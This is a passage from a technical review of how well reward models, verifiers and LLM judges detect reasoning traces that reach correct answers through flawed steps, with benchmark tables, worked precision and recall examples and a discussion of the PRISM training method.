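CoVo may even favour some unsound traces. It rewards a model for preferring its final answer from early on, but Gai and colleagues found that early commitment was a warning sign on CommonsenseQA, even when the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues tested CoVo on the same benchmark and found that right answers had an average consistency of 0.89. These results are compatible because a model that already knows the answer will usually be right but can still justify it poorly. To find out whether consistency is related to the validity of the steps, researchers would have to compare valid and invalid traces that reach the same right answer. The iGSM problems would make that comparison easy because a program checks every step.

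## How much faulty reasoning do the filters miss?

Every filter on reasoning keeps some flawed positives and discards some sound traces. Researchers measure these mistakes with recall, the share of flawed positives that a filter flags, and precision, the share of flagged traces that are flawed positives.

Suppose a policy model writes 1,000 traces that reach the right answer, and 300 of them are flawed, about the same share as in ProcessBench. A filter flags 60% of the flawed traces and 10% of the sound ones.

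| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Kept | 120 | 630 | 750 |

The filter removes 180 of the 300 flawed traces (60% recall), and 180 of the 250 traces it removes are flawed (72% precision). 16% of the traces it keeps are also flawed.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 50 of the 1,000 traces were flawed, the same filter would flag 30 flawed traces and 95 sound ones, and its precision would fall to 24%. On easy problems, where flaws are rare, most of the traces it discards would be sound.

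A second filter may or may not help. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first when measured on all 1,000 traces, but it checks only the 750 that the first one passed.

| Second filter | Flawed traces kept | Sound traces kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 630 | 16.0% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 48 | 567 | 7.8% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 120 | 630 | 16.0% |
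| Misses the same flaws but flags different sound traces | 120 | 560 | 17.6% |

The last row could describe two judges that miss the same subtle errors but reject traces over different harmless details. The second judge then removes only sound traces, so the share of flawed traces among those kept goes up. A majority vote can't catch the missed errors, because it returns the most common answer whether or not the derivation is sound (*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, 2026).

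The answer check that comes before these filters also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they accept 86 to 93% of the right ones. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58% of the right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation.

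### Finding the wrong step in 521 solutions

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on the 521 flawed positives in ProcessBench. A model succeeded on a case only if it identified the first wrong step. The table shows some of the models' success rates. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, weights every case equally.

| Reward model | GSM8K (7 cases) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Published average | All 521 cases |
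|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K labels | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 7B, consensus filtering | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 72B, consensus filtering | 28.6 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

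The published averages range from 3.8% to 58.1%, but they weight the seven GSM8K cases as heavily as the 259 from Omni-MATH. One more success on GSM8K raises a model's average by 3.6 points, while one more on Omni-MATH raises it by 0.1. Skywork-PRM-7B ranks above EurusPRM-Stage1 only because it solved four of the GSM8K cases and EurusPRM-Stage1 solved two. If every case is weighted equally, the range is 3.7% to 65.6%, so even the best model failed on about a third of the cases.

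Many of these reward models seem to base their scores mainly on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the open models, including the Skywork and Eurus ones in the table, each gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer. A model that scores this way is likely to miss faulty reasoning when the answer is right.

The weakest model found the first error in 18.9% of all flawed MATH solutions, but in only 9.6% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with consensus filtering found it in 68% of both groups. A reward model can therefore find errors just as often when the final answer is right, at least on competition problems of this level.

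### Flagging a solution without finding the step

Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench to choose a detector for FAPO, using the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer. A model only has to classify each solution as flawed or not, which is easier than finding the faulty step. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall for the example of 1,000 traces, 300 of them flawed.

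| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound traces discarded | Flawed traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% | 49.9 | 95 | 169 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% | 81.8 | 94 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 | 129 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 | 48 | 28 |
| FAPO's detector (4B) | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 | 39 | 26 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed almost no flawed solutions, but three in ten of its flags were wrong. Ding and colleagues found that it and several other models gave too much weight to minor faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified. FAPO's detector was made by training this model to locate errors, which lowered recall by 6.5 points and raised precision by 18.1 points. The detector also scored higher than Qwen3-32B, the model that had labelled its training data.

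A model can achieve high recall on this benchmark without identifying the actual error. If a solution contains both an unsimplified fraction and an invalid step, a judge that flags only the fraction gets full credit. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 91% of the flawed solutions here, but in the Qwen team's test it found the first wrong step in about two-thirds of flawed solutions. The two tests may average their subsets differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model misidentifies the faulty step in many of the solutions it correctly flags.

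Both tests use the older solutions in ProcessBench, so a detector that does well on them may do worse on long traces with false starts and corrections.

### Removing the problem statement

A reward model needs the problem statement to check whether a solution uses the right facts. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much four open reward models depended on that statement. The researchers varied the input to each model, which scored several solutions to a problem and selected the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected answers over four mathematics benchmarks.

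| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 | Llama 8B process model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with a different problem | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No reward model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

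Without the problem in their input, the Skywork models chose almost as well as before. But they had added only two or three points with it, so there was little to lose. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had added, which is more than a quarter.

Replacing the problem with a different one hurt the reward models' selections more than removing it, and selecting with the Llama models then gave worse results than not selecting. Changing the numbers in the problem also altered the scores more than deleting the problem did. The scores therefore depended on the problem when one was given, and on whether it fit the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models score whether the text is consistent, not whether the solution follows from the problem.

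A more charitable explanation for part of the result is that solutions usually repeat the facts they use. A reader can check "4 × 15 = 60; 100 − 60 = 40" without seeing the ticket problem, but can't tell whether a group discount or booking fee in a solution was missing from the problem. This matters because invented premises can lead to the right answer, and the iGSM checker found hundreds of invalid traces that looked fine until it compared them with the problem.

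The four reward models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. A later experiment, which used much stronger models and changed the reference answer instead of the problem, also found a strong preference for consistency.

### Giving the judge the right answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without planting any errors. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a false step. About 16% of the right answers were therefore flawed positives.

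Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then checked the solutions for errors, with and without the reference answer. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it. Guessing would score 0.5.

Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, that share fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. The instructions warned the models that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

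Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the models flagged that solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference answer. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error at a step in the middle of the solution, so the mismatch at the end led them to reject valid reasoning.

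This is a problem for training pipelines, because a filter for flawed positives checks only solutions that match the reference answer. FAPO's detector also receives that answer in its prompt. Its results on FlawedPositiveBench show that a model can work well under these conditions, but a judge's average score over solutions with right and wrong answers would overstate how well it detects flawed positives.

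The physics study has only 24 flawed positives, and their labels are uncertain. Physicists' judgments of whether a solution contained an error matched the outcome of a separate debate between language models in 79% of cases. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed positives. The direction of the answer-swapping results is much more certain because it was the same for all seven models.

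### Approving a wrong step or rejecting a right one

A stricter filter usually approves fewer wrong steps but rejects more right ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that approving wrong steps does more damage than rejecting right ones. Their argument is clearest when a reward model approves or rejects whole solutions and a developer picks one of the approved solutions.

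Let *p* be the share of solutions that are sound, *a* the chance that the reward model approves a flawed one, and *b* the chance that it rejects a sound one. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the chosen solution is sound approaches

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

In the filter example, *p* is 0.7, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, so the limit is 84%, the same as the share of the 750 traces that are sound. Sampling more solutions can't raise this limit. If the filter never approved a flawed solution, the limit would be 100%, and the developer would only need more samples to make up for the sound solutions the filter wrongly rejected.

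When *a* isn't zero, wrong rejections also lower the limit, but by less. Reducing *b* from 0.1 to 0 would raise the limit from 84% to 85.4%. An equal reduction in *a*, from 0.4 to 0.3, would raise it to 87.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues extend the argument to reinforcement learning, where it is weaker. With a standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/β), where *r* is the step's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, an undeserved 0.5 points of reward multiplies a wrong step's odds relative to the alternatives by about 150, but an undeserved loss of 0.5 points divides a right step's odds by the same factor.

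An experiment by Ding and colleagues also suggests that wrong rejections can harm training. When they ran FAPO with the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the detector, the policy model did worse than with the trained detector. The untrained detector misses fewer flawed solutions, so the policy model probably did worse because the detector often flags sound ones. Missing a flaw may be the worse mistake when there are plenty of samples to choose from, but penalizing sound reasoning teaches the policy model to avoid such reasoning.

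### What PRISM changes

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the excess approvals to the training data. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so most step labels are positive. Standard training scores each step separately, and a reward model can do well by approving almost anything that sounds plausible.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of next steps that follow the same partial solution. If r₊ is the score of the right step and r₋ that of the wrong one, the loss is

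L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the right step pulls ahead, whatever the two scores are individually.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more without new labels, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. In the ticket problem, for example, "100 − 60 = 40" is correct, but it comes too early as a first step because nothing has established that the tickets cost 60 euros.

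Agrawal and colleagues ordered the training pairs from easy to hard and left out any pair in which the starting model scored the wrong step higher. They considered those pairs too difficult to learn from reliably, but such pairs are also the clearest examples of the fault PRISM is supposed to fix. Some of the labels are probably also wrong, since *Checking the Checkers* puts the error rate in PRM800K at about 20%.

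With PRISM, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter reward model approved 47.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, a benchmark for judging individual steps, down from 69.3%. The share of right steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Right steps are about six times as common as wrong ones in this benchmark, so the model rejected about two more right steps for each additional wrong step it caught.

| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Before PRISM | After PRISM |
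|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps approved | 98 | 66 |
| Right steps rejected | 37 | 109 |
| Total | 134 | 175 |

(The counts follow from the published error rates and precision, and the totals reflect rounding.)

PRISM avoids about 31 wrong approvals in exchange for 72 wrong rejections. This is a good trade for a developer with far more traces than they need, but a poor one if sound solutions to hard problems are already scarce.

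ProcessBench shows the same trade-off. On MATH, the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, fell slightly on three of the four problem sets.

The reward model still became more useful for choosing solutions and guiding a search. Using it as the reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on OlympiadBench. These tests measure only whether answers are correct, so they don't show whether the policy model's reasoning became sounder.

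### Other samples and internal activations

Some detectors use evidence from outside the trace. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, compare a model's main response with five further samples. Their method, RACE, first has a small model extract the steps that support the answer, then adds up four warning signs:

- the other samples' reasoning contradicts those steps
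- the samples give different answers
- the main reasoning makes the sampled answers hard to predict
- the full trace mentions many names and other entities that don't appear in the extracted steps

In one example, a question asks where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four responses answer New York, but they disagree about which company it is. New York would look reliable in a vote on answers, but comparing the reasoning shows that the model was guessing.

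Wang and colleagues measured RACE's performance by AUROC, the percentage chance that a response with a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than one with a right answer. Guessing would score 50. RACE scored between 72 and 91 for seven reasoning models on four sets of factual questions, usually beating the best method based on answers alone by a few points. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, RACE scored 81.0 for QwQ-32B, compared with 78.2 for a measure of disagreement among answers.

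In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the model's internal computations instead. At each step, they compare the next-token predictions read from the model's later layers with those of its final layer. They interpret a large difference as deep processing and a small one as shallow pattern matching. Their detector checks whether this measure fluctuates early in the trace, whether later steps attend to earlier steps with unusually low or high values, and whether any steps combine high values with uncertain wording.

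On the same scale, the detector scored between 65 and 80 on mathematics, science and multi-step factual questions. GPT-4o did better on science traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 70.5 by reading the trace, while the detector scored 65.3. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which did so well on ProcessBench, scored only 54 to 56 on the mathematics traces. Those traces came from long-reasoning models, so skill at checking tidy solutions may not carry over to them. The activation method also needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

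Neither set of scores measures how many flawed positives a filter would catch. Wang and colleagues label a response by whether its final answer is wrong, and Sun and colleagues focus on persuasive reasoning that leads to faulty conclusions. A pipeline that has already checked the answers needs a detector that can separate sound from unsound reasoning among traces with correct answers.

### Which faults get through?

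False statements are easier to catch than missing ones. Agrawal and colleagues report a PRMBench score for each kind of fault, combining success at identifying correct steps with success at identifying wrong ones. The table gives the scores of the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after PRISM, with examples based on the ticket problem.

| Fault | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
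| False claim | "4 × 15 = 50" | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | The tickets cost 60 euros, then "100 − 50 = 50" | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Missing prerequisite | "100 − 60 = 40", with no source for the 60 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| Circular argument | The tickets cost 60 because the change is 40, and the change is 40 because the tickets cost 60 | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Redundant step | Multiplying 4 by 15 twice | 49.1 | 53.5 |

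A filter that misses a redundant step does little harm, but circular arguments and missing prerequisites can leave a solution with no real support for its answer. PRISM helped most with these two errors, perhaps because its extra training pairs consist of steps that come too early.

Stronger judges also overlook missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes 17 cases in which a verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether a solution was complete. The researchers read all 17 and found that in ten of them the verifier had accepted a solution that lacked an important step. Most of those ten solutions could plausibly have become correct proofs with the step filled in. Only two of the verifier's mistakes came from being too strict about a repeated argument.

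Omissions are also common among flawed positives, and neglected preconditions were the largest group in the classification by Mang and colleagues. The number of omissions a filter misses depends partly on what counts as a flaw. In the physics study, a missing proof didn't count as an error if the claim was plausible, but a rubric for a mathematics problem might require the proof.

Invented premises are even harder to detect when the arithmetic that follows is correct. The invented discount and booking fee in the ticket example contradict nothing else in the trace, and the correct final answer gives no sign of an error, so a judge has to compare each premise with the problem. Even that comparison may not reveal the error if the policy model and the judge both treat the same false claim as true.
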